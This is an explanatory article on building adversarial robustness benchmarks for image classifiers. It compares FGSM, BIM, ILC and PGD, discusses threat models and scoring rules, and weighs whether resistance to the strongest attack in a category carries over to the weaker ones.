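# Building an adversarial robustness benchmark from the strongest attack of each category, and whether robustness to one attack carries over to others

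## Adversarial attacks and how robustness is scored

An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for a slightly changed input, called an adversarial example, on which a machine-learning model makes a mistake. Attacks are most studied in image classification, where the change is often too faint for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the answer given by the image network GoogLeNet. A model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer under such changes, and a defence is any method for making a model robust.

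Researchers have published dozens of attacks, many of them close variants of one another, so anyone who builds a benchmark has to choose among them. One option is to sort the attacks into categories, keep the strongest of each, and judge every defence by its worst result. This saves a great deal of computing, but it assumes that a model which withstands the strongest attack in a category also withstands the weaker ones. Testing that assumption requires defining what the attacker may do and what the robustness score measures.

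### Threat models and budgets

The strongest attack can only be identified under a fixed set of rules. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls these rules the threat model and divides them into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A malware author, for instance, gains only if the model classifies a malicious file as harmless.

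The attacker's capabilities determine what counts as "slightly changed". Most papers choose a distance measure and allow any input within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is usually a norm of the difference δ between the original and changed images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in δ, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values.

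Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each number change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses that budget for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a score under one norm does not settle the score under the other. Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single number by 0.5 meets the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

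*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that attacks produce with it. Norms also don't account for rotations, colour shifts and many other changes an attacker could make. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend norms on the grounds that a model that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in realistic settings too, even though resisting such changes doesn't make it safe there.

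That leaves knowledge. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, sort attacks into four access categories:

- White-box attacks use the model's full internals, including the gradient of its loss with respect to the input.
- Transfer attacks use a substitute model, on which the attacker crafts inputs in the hope that they also fool the target.
- Score-based attacks query the target and use the probabilities it returns.
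- Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class.

Researchers normally test a defence with white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule from cryptography, also supports this choice because it says that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret. Classifying attackers by their access began in image classification and is now also used for LLMs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts attackers into black-, grey- and white-box, and adds limits on queries, computation and time.

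### Four gradient attacks

The four attacks most important below are white-box attacks, and they share almost all their math. Here x is the original input, y is its true class, and L(x, y) is the loss, which is large when the model gives y a low probability. The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1.

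Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Close to x, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker maximizes that sum by changing every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is the sign of its gradient entry. This takes only one gradient computation.

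Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single jump into a walk. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the original input and repeats a smaller step of size α:

x₀ = x, then xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. BIM improves on FGSM only by recomputing the gradient at each new point, so the two attacks are identical when BIM takes a single step of size α = ε.

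The same paper added the iterative least-likely class method (ILC). ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has a thousand classes, and an untargeted attack on it tends to produce dull errors such as one breed of sled dog for another. ILC instead picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image, y_LL, and walks towards it:

x₀ = x, then xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y_LL)))

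The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for the chosen class. The starting point, step size and number of steps are the same as in BIM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, keeps BIM's update and changes the starting point:

x₀ = x + u, with u random inside the budget, then xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

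"Projection" means returning the perturbed image to the allowed set, which for an ℓ∞ budget is the clipping already described. A random start also lets the attacker run PGD many times on one image and keep the best result, whereas BIM follows the same path every time. Carlini and colleagues consider PGD and BIM nearly identical and advise against running both as separate tests.

"Accuracy under PGD" is incomplete without the step size and number of steps, because none of these definitions fixes either. At ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the rule that Kurakin and colleagues used gives ten steps of size 1, while Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran BIM with 20 steps of size 0.15 · ε in the white-box setting.

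How much the extra steps buy is an empirical matter. Kurakin and colleagues tried FGSM, BIM and ILC on Inception v3, an ImageNet network with no defence, and measured how often its top answer was still right:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 35.3% | 33.3% | 30.4% | 36.3% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 12.7% | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| ILC | 20.6% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Each cell comes from its own random draw of 102 images, and accuracy on the unchanged images ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across the draws, so a gap of a few points means little. The gap between ILC and the other two attacks at ε = 8 and above is far too large to be explained by this variation. It is also surprising given the attacks' definitions, because ILC must make the model predict a specified wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong prediction, as FGSM and BIM do.

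The researchers then printed the images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. This reversed the order of the attacks by strength. At ε = 16, accuracy was 36.4% under FGSM, 49.0% under BIM and 60.0% under ILC, probably because the camera wiped out the finer changes that the iterative methods make. Which attack is strongest therefore depends on the threat model, and printing and photographing the images changes the threat model.

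### Where one step is enough

For example, a classifier with two inputs and weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "positive" is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂, each by ε. With ε = 0.25, the input becomes (0.25, 0.55). The new score is 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so the classifier gets it wrong.

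Changing an input can lower the score by at most ε times the size of its weight, so the largest possible total drop is 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75, which FGSM achieved. BIM with steps of 0.05 reaches the same perturbation after five steps, and PGD reaches it from any random start, given enough steps. With only two classes, the least likely one is "negative", so ILC takes the same steps as BIM. On a linear model, the four attacks therefore find the same perturbation, and robustness to any one of them implies robustness to the others.

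Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect at a larger scale. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25. They also explained why tiny changes add up. With n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the score by ε · m · n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

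They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well. These networks are made up of many linear pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a straight line from an image in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more creases than one in a random direction, which is the opposite of what the linear account predicts.

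A single bend in the score can make BIM succeed where FGSM fails. If we add the term 4 · max(0, x₂ − 0.5), which is zero until x₂ passes 0.5 and then climbs steeply, to the score above and widen the budget to ε = 0.3, the score and gradient at the original input stay the same, with the score at 0.7. FGSM jumps to (0.2, 0.6), where the new term adds 0.4 and brings the score to +0.2, so the attack fails. BIM with steps of 0.1 goes through (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.5) and reaches the same point on its third step. Raising x₂ now raises the score, so the fourth step goes back to (0.2, 0.5). The score there is −0.1, so the classifier errs on an input that a test with FGSM alone would have recorded as safe.

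### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

The quantity everyone wants is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy this way and note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for norm budgets, even for a network with a single layer. What people report in practice is accuracy under an attack A:

Acc(f, A) = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

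Here f is the model, N is the number of test inputs, and the bracket equals 1 when the model still classifies the attacked input correctly. The formula checks only the one changed version of each image that A produced. If that version fools the model, the model is not robust on that image. If it doesn't, some other version still might. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Adding a second attack, and counting an image as correct only if both attacks fail on it, can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

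Accuracy under a weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues measured the same CIFAR-10 network at 50.0% accuracy under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. They also point to an earlier defence, evaluated only with FGSM, with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. No classifier could reach that accuracy against the strongest attack, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey rectangle.

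Many published defences are less robust than first reported. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 published models with stronger attacks and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, warn that tuning a defence against a known attack may make it good at obstructing that attack without removing the model's adversarial examples. Using attacks that do not need gradients, they cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to nearly zero.

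Verification methods prove, for a given image, that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it occasionally matches the upper bound found by attacks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest safe, so the classifier's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) repaired PGD and brought measured accuracy on one model to within 0.46% of the proven lower bound. Both results concern small networks, and the second concerns networks trained with verification in mind. For large networks, the proofs take too much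 computation or give bounds that are too loose, so only the upper bound is available.

### Adversarial training

The defence that recurs in nearly every comparison is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs made afresh as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

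where θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, attacks them using the current weights, updates the weights on the results, and moves on to the next batch. The attacks have to be fresh because each update changes which inputs fool the model.

The inner maximum is as intractable in training as in testing, so the trainer has to substitute a particular attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss; on handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) extended the method to ImageNet, applying a one-step version of ILC to 16 of the 32 images in each batch. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which required seven gradient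 computations per batch to build the attacks alone. Their CIFAR-10 network was also less accurate on ordinary images, classifying 87.3% correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after normal training. They accepted these drawbacks because they expected a network that resists PGD to resist every other attack that relies on gradients.

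## What a benchmark of one attack per category assumes

If Mądry and colleagues were right about PGD, a benchmark needs only one gradient-based attack. Extending that reasoning to other kinds of attack gives a design in three steps:

1. Sort the known attacks into categories, for example by the information they use.
2. In each category, keep the attack that leaves models with the lowest accuracy. This is the category's representative attack.
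3. Run every representative on every test image, and count an image as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all of them.

The scoring rule in step 3 is the per-example worst case. If S is the set of representatives, the score of a model f is

Acc(f, S) = (1/N) · Σ min over A in S of 1[f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

The minimum is 0 as soon as one attack fools the model on image i, and 1 if every attack fails.

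### Reasons for the design

The main reason to limit the number of attacks is running time. Two earlier benchmarks proposed attacking every test image with 11 attacks. *RoBIC* (2021), a fast robustness benchmark, uses a few fast attacks instead, because a benchmark is only useful if it can evaluate many models.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, report that a PGD variant reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 58.4% in about 5 minutes. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, reduced it to 55.5% but took about 104 minutes. A single attack on the margin, which is the gap between the score of the true class and the best wrong one, reduced it to 56.0% in about 2 minutes. On their CIFAR-100 network, accuracy was 5.9 points higher under the PGD variant than under AutoAttack, but only 0.2 points higher under the margin attack. A single attack can therefore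 come close to an ensemble in a small fraction of the time, but how close depends on which attack is used.

A fixed set of attacks also makes defences comparable, because each defence gets a single score on the same attacks. Carlini and colleagues criticise papers that instead test two defences on different attacks and conclude that A is more robust against one attack and B against another.

A fixed set of attacks stops researchers from choosing easy ones to test their own defence. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes an imaginary defence with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. This defence has failed, because an attacker would use the third attack, but a table of the three results can give the impression that it mostly works.

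### Two assumptions and ten images

The design gives the right answer if two things are true:

- Within each category, the strongest attack breaks every input that its relatives break. An attack "breaks" an input if it finds an allowed change that makes the model err.
- Together, the categories cover everything the attacker can do under the threat model.

An invented example shows what happens when the assumption about relatives fails. Four attacks with the same budget produce these results on ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack:

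| Attack | Category | Images broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | gradient | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| Margin-loss attack | gradient | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 60% |
| FGSM | gradient | 1, 2, 7 | 70% |
| Score-based attack | score | 1, 8 | 80% |

PGD is the strongest of the three gradient attacks, so the benchmark keeps PGD and the score-based attack. Together they break images 1 to 5 and image 8, which gives a robust accuracy of 40%. Running all four attacks also breaks images 6 and 7, which lowers robust accuracy to 20%. The benchmark's figure is twice as high because PGD, though strongest on average, misses two images that the other gradient attacks break.

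The missing images can also change the ranking of defences. Suppose PGD and the score-based attack together break seven of a second model's images, and the other two attacks break no more. The second model scores 30% whether we run two attacks or four, so it ranks below the first model on the benchmark (30% against 40%) but above it when we run all four attacks (30% against 20%).

When PGD misses an image that FGSM breaks, the score can still be correct if the representative of another category happens to break it, but that isn't the case here. Choosing the second attack greedily, by the number of surviving images it breaks, wouldn't help either, because each of the three remaining attacks breaks exactly one.

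Real gaps are usually smaller than the one in the table. Carlini and colleagues note that the single worst attack often gives a result very close to the per-example worst case. The table shows only that a large gap is possible even when everyone agrees on which attack is strongest.

### How FGSM can succeed where PGD fails

FGSM can fool a model on an image where PGD fails, even though PGD takes the same kind of step many times, because PGD's small steps can get stuck where one large step would not.

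Suppose a classifier has one input and is correct as long as its score is above zero. An attacker can change the input by an amount t, up to 0.4 in either direction. The score is 0.5 at t = 0, falls to 0.4 at t = 0.1, climbs back to 0.5 at t = 0.2, and then drops steadily to −0.3 at t = 0.4. For negative t, the score rises from 0.5 as t moves away from zero.

At the original input, the score falls as t increases, so FGSM jumps to t = 0.4 and causes an error. BIM with steps of 0.04 moves to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. At 0.12, the score rises with t, so BIM steps back to 0.08 and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12, however many steps it takes.

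PGD starts from a random point between −0.4 and 0.4 and succeeds only if that point is beyond t = 0.2, which happens one time in four. With a single start, PGD therefore usually misses an error that FGSM always finds with one gradient computation. Ten random starts would raise PGD's chance of success to about 94%.

### Guarantees, scores and averages

The statement "a model that resists the strongest attack also resists the weaker ones" can mean three things, only one of which is true by definition.

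If we could prove that a model correctly classifies every point within ε of an image, FGSM, BIM and ILC would all fail on that image, because with a budget of ε they can only produce points in that region. The same would be true of any other attack with that budget, including attacks not yet invented. The proof would not cover attacks with a larger budget or other changes that go beyond ε, such as a rotation that changes some pixel values by more than ε.

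High accuracy under PGD is not such a guarantee. Ten runs of 20 steps test 210 points, including the starting points. For a CIFAR-10 image, the changes allowed under an ℓ∞ budget form a 3,072-dimensional box with 2³⁰⁷² corners. FGSM normally ends at one of these corners, and PGD may never test that corner. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured using that attack. This difference is large when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. We can't determine its size from PGD's score alone.

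Knowing only that models have lower accuracy under PGD than under FGSM is even weaker evidence. In the invented table, PGD breaks 50% of the images and FGSM breaks 30%. Given only these figures, PGD might break all of the images that FGSM breaks, or none of them, so accuracy under both attacks together could be anything from 20% to 50%. Here it is 40%, but calculating that requires the result for each image, which published accuracy tables usually leave out.

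### What the loss can and cannot prove

PGD does not search for errors directly. It searches for a high loss, usually the cross-entropy:

L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. For one range of values, this loss does settle whether the model is right.

If the model errs, some wrong class has a probability at least as high as p, the probability of the correct class. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2 (about 0.69). So the model correctly classifies any point with a loss below ln 2, and if the maximum loss over the whole budget is below ln 2, it makes no error anywhere within the budget. Both *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) and Le and colleagues prove this threshold for a single point.

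PGD returns the highest loss it has found, which is only a lower bound on the maximum loss within the budget. If it stops at a loss of 0.5, another point in the budget may have a loss of 3. Ruling out errors requires an upper bound, which verification methods provide.

A loss above ln 2 doesn't prove an error either. With K classes, the correct class needs only slightly more probability than any other class, so p can be barely above 1/K and the loss can come close to ln K. ln K is about 2.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Between ln 2 and ln K, the model may be right or wrong. With two classes, both limits are ln 2, so the loss determines whether the model is right.

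As a result, an attack that looks for the highest loss can prefer a correctly classified point to an error. Suppose it has found two points on a three-class problem, with the true class listed first:

| Probabilities | Loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | correct |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.80 | wrong |

An attack that keeps the point with the highest loss can report an image as safe even though it found an adversarial example. With ten classes, a correctly classified point whose true class has probability 0.11 has a loss of 2.21, while a misclassified point whose true class has probability 0.49 has a loss of only 0.71. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this example, and the effect grows with the number of classes.

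They also show that this can happen on a linear classifier. The classifier has two inputs and three classes, with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), so it correctly predicts class 1. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. Using all of it to raise x₂ gives the highest loss, 0.97, but the scores are then (0.2, 0, 0) and the prediction is still class 1. Raising both inputs by about 0.57 instead gives scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the prediction changes to class 3, although the loss is only 0.92. More steps or restarts would not help an attack that keeps the highest-loss point, because that point is correctly classified. The attack would succeed only if it checked the model's prediction at every step and passed through a misclassified point on the way.

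To fix this, Robey and colleagues propose maximizing the margin. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the point where that class's score exceeds the true class's score by the most. They prove that if the largest of these margins is positive, the point is an adversarial example, and that if it is zero or negative, none exists. In the linear example, the largest margin is about 0.13, so a margin attack finds the error. But the proof requires the true maximum, and on a deep network a margin attack can get stuck just as PGD can.

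Results from Le and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss matters on real networks too. They ran the same PGD variant once with the cross-entropy and once with a loss based on the margin, on one network per dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, margin-based loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.4% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet | 29.4% | 27.3% |

The margin-based loss was stronger each time, by 0.8 to 4.7 points. These averages don't show whether the cross-entropy version broke some images that the margin-based one missed, and the decision to drop it depends on that.

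Le and colleagues also prove that the same mismatch can affect comparisons between models. Suppose that one model assigns class probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), with the correct class first, everywhere within the budget of every image, and that an attack can always change a second model's probabilities to (0.45, 0.55, 0) but cannot raise its loss further. The first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 0%, yet the first has the higher worst-case loss. A benchmark should therefore score models by their errors and use the loss only to run the attacks.

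### What the categories may leave out

The other assumption is that the categories cover the attacker's options, and whether it holds depends on how we define the categories. If we sort attacks by the access they require, the categories overlap, because anyone who has a model's gradients can also read its output scores and so run every score-based attack. If gradient attacks made perfect use of that access, including a score-based attack would add nothing to the benchmark.

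A gradient-free attack serves as a check on the gradient attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise looking for images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. There should be very few, and finding many is strong evidence of gradient masking. In the invented table, image 8 would be one to investigate. Croce and colleagues found a real case on RobustBench, where a score-based attack called Square Attack lowered one model's robust accuracy by more than 10 points below the level the white-box attacks had reached.

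Access categories don't separate types of perturbation, though, so all four attacks in the table could be limited to the same small pixel changes. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) distinguish defenders who know all, some or none of the attacks they will face, and consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification because attackers can use both existing methods and ones that researchers have yet to develop. A defender who prepares only for imperceptible changes knows none of the relevant attacks if the attacker covers part of the image with a visible patch.

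A model's robustness can depend heavily on the norm used to limit the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms and found that models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. A benchmark with one attack from every access category would miss this weakness if all the attacks were limited to ℓ∞ changes.

*Position* (2024) points out that an attacker may apply several perturbations to the same image in sequence. A model could withstand every small rotation and every small colour shift but fail when an image has both, and a benchmark that tests each type of change separately would miss this failure.

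Attacks designed for a particular defence are the hardest to include. Carlini and colleagues consider these adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation, because researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on existing defences, and these attacks may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. No fixed attack can represent this category, since each adaptive attack depends on the defence. Croce and colleagues deal with this partly by restricting which defences RobustBench admits. They exclude models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimization loop when classifying an image, because no standard set of attacks works reliably on them. They also accept adaptive evaluations from outside researchers. Restricting the defences makes the coverage assumption more plausible, but the scores then apply to fewer defences.

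### Three ways to combine the results

Once several attacks have run, their results still have to become one number. The three common rules give very different answers for the ten images:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | mean accuracy over the four attacks | 65% |
| Worst attack | lowest accuracy under any one attack | 50% |
| Per-example worst case | share of images that no attack breaks | 20% |

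The per-example score is never higher than the worst-attack score, which is never higher than the average. The appropriate score depends on what the attacker can do.

The average makes sense if the defender knows how often attackers will use each attack, as Dai and colleagues note, and can weight the attacks accordingly. Otherwise it is easy to inflate. Adding six attacks that break nothing would raise the average in the table from 65% to 86% without changing the model or the danger to it. The other two scores would stay the same. Croce and colleagues list average-case reporting among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

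The worst-attack score fits an attacker who tries several attacks, picks the most successful and uses it on every image. Dai and colleagues define worst-case error over a set of attacks this way, and also define a competitiveness ratio that compares a model's accuracy with the best achievable under each attack. The worst-attack score misses images that only the other attacks break. Goodfellow gives an extreme example with n images and n attacks, where each attack breaks a different image and so has an error rate of 1/n. With 100 images, the worst-attack score is 99% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image succeeds every time.

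Scoring each example by its worst case models an attacker who can try every attack on it. *Position* argues that worst-case scoring is more realistic where security is critical, because an attacker is likely to exploit any vulnerability. The choice between averaging and taking the worst case also makes a large difference on real models. For the ten models in *Auto-ART*, average robustness over several norms was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ score, and worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below it.

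Per-example scoring can also save computing time. Once one attack has broken an image, the others can skip it, which is how Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack. In the table, running the attacks from strongest to weakest takes 10 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 22 single-image attacks instead of 40. This weakens the case for keeping only one attack per category, since each extra attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. But the saving is small on a very robust model, because most images remain unbroken.

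The rule assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on an image and see which one works. Goodfellow explains that this is realistic for someone with a copy of the model, or with enough access to query it. It may be too pessimistic if the service bans accounts that submit suspicious inputs and the attacker has no copy to practise on, or if the attacker doesn't know the image in advance and has little time to act.

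Models that use randomness cause a different problem, because an input that fools the model once may not do so again. A model that errs at random on 5% of queries would fail at least one of 20 attacks on about 64% of images, even if none of the attacks had any effect. Goodfellow suggests running the model several times on each attacked input and choosing the input that works best for the attacker on average.

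## PGD as a stand-in for every gradient attack

Gradient attacks are the category in which researchers have argued most explicitly that one attack can represent the rest. Mądry and colleagues proposed that PGD does about as well as any first-order attack, meaning any attack that relies only on gradients. They supported this with an experiment on the loss and tests on two trained networks. Other researchers then spent years attacking networks trained the same way.

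### A hundred thousand starts

The loss can have many local maxima within the budget, and the one PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues therefore measured how much it matters which maximum PGD reaches.

They ran PGD on images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, starting at random points within the budget and continuing until the loss stopped rising. For a handful of images, they repeated this 100,000 times. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained against PGD, although the losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

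The end points of two runs were typically about as far apart as two random points in the budget. The loss dipped along the straight line between them but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the networks' loss seems to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

From this, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They added that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might exist, but that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. In 100,000 runs, a peak that attracts one random start in 33,000 would turn up about 95% of the time, but a peak that attracts one in ten million would turn up only about 1% of the time.

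Some later papers cite the conjecture as if it were a result. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (Liu and Tsang, 2020), which aims to improve on PGD, says that PGD "is shown to be the universal first-order adversary". In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018), the introduction says that Mądry and colleagues "suggest" the idea, but the abstract treats it as shown and a later section calls it a fact. The original paper partly encourages this reading, since it predicts that a network robust to PGD will withstand a range of attacks that includes "all current approaches".

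Even if the conjecture is true, it isn't enough for a benchmark, because it concerns the loss and a benchmark counts errors. Suppose PGD attacks a two-class network on one image from many starts, and its final losses range from 0.65 to 0.73. These losses are tightly clustered, as the conjecture predicts. But a two-class network errs when its loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so some of these starts fool the network and others don't. An attack that reaches a slightly higher loss than PGD, or uses more starts, could break many images of this kind.

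### Results on the two trained networks

Mądry and colleagues trained one network per dataset against PGD and then attacked each network with white-box access. The CW attack in the table is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin-based loss.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
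| PGD, longer run | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 20 starts | 89.3% (100 steps) | not reported |
| Targeted | 92.7% (40 steps) | not reported |
| CW loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

FGSM is the weakest attack on both networks, as the conjecture predicts. It was also weaker than PGD on a narrower CIFAR-10 network, which had 51.7% accuracy under FGSM and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. Robustness did not carry over in the opposite direction, from FGSM to PGD, since the CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM examples had 0% accuracy under PGD.

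We can't tell from these totals whether PGD broke every image that FGSM broke. The paper has a little evidence from five CIFAR-10 images, for which the researchers traced how the loss changed between the original image and each attacked version. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster at first, but PGD had always reached a higher loss by the edge of the budget.

The MNIST column also shows that one run of PGD wasn't enough, even though the losses clustered. Going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy by another 3.9 points, or about 390 of the 10,000 test images. A benchmark that used the single 40-step run as its representative attack would miss this drop, which is larger than the entire 3.2-point drop from FGSM.

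The best variant of PGD also depends on the network. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on both of these networks, even though the CW attack had ten more steps on CIFAR-10, but Le and colleagues found the CW loss stronger on all three of theirs. The best variant of FGSM depends on the network too. When Mądry and colleagues shifted each CIFAR-10 image by a small random amount before the FGSM step, the attack became weaker against the PGD-trained network (60.3% accuracy, up from 56.1%) but stronger against the same architecture with no defence (25.1%, down from 32.7%).

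### BIM and ILC on PGD-trained networks

The most direct figure for BIM is 45.09% accuracy, which Zheng and colleagues measured on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's lab. They ran PGD for 100 steps without a random start, which is BIM as defined above. Liu and Tsang ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD on a CIFAR-10 network from the same lab and measured 45.31%. The difference is about 22 images in 10,000, so the starting point hardly matters on this dataset. On MNIST, BIM should be a weaker attack than PGD because it cannot benefit from restarts.

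ILC is a harder case. The nearest figure in the paper by Mądry and colleagues is for a targeted attack on MNIST, which left accuracy at 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for PGD with the same number of steps and starts. The table doesn't specify the target class, so this may not be ILC exactly, but both attacks steer the image towards a chosen wrong answer.

A gap of half a point could be luck, because PGD's result varies with its random start. Liu and Tsang report five runs of 200-step PGD on a similar MNIST network, with an average accuracy of 92.79% and a low of 92.56%. The targeted attack's advantage is about twice that difference, so it is probably real. PGD with 20 starts was still much stronger than the single targeted run.

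A targeted attack could beat PGD even if the conjecture were exactly true. With three or more classes, a correctly classified point can have a higher loss than a misclassified one, so PGD, which maximizes the loss, may miss the misclassified point. A targeted attack may find it by raising the probability of one wrong class instead. ILC is targeted, so a benchmark has less reason to drop it than the other two relatives of PGD.

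Zheng and colleagues also ran ILC, an iterative attack towards the least likely class, on an ImageNet network. With a budget of only 2/255, it reduced accuracy to 16.43%, compared with about 70% under FGSM with a random start. But that network had not been trained against PGD, so the result is little evidence of whether resistance to PGD carries over to ILC.

### Where FGSM beats PGD

PGD is not the strongest gradient attack in every transfer setting. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues crafted adversarial images on a network with a different architecture (labeled B) and tested them on the PGD-trained network. That network classified 95.4% of the FGSM images correctly and 96.4% of the PGD images.

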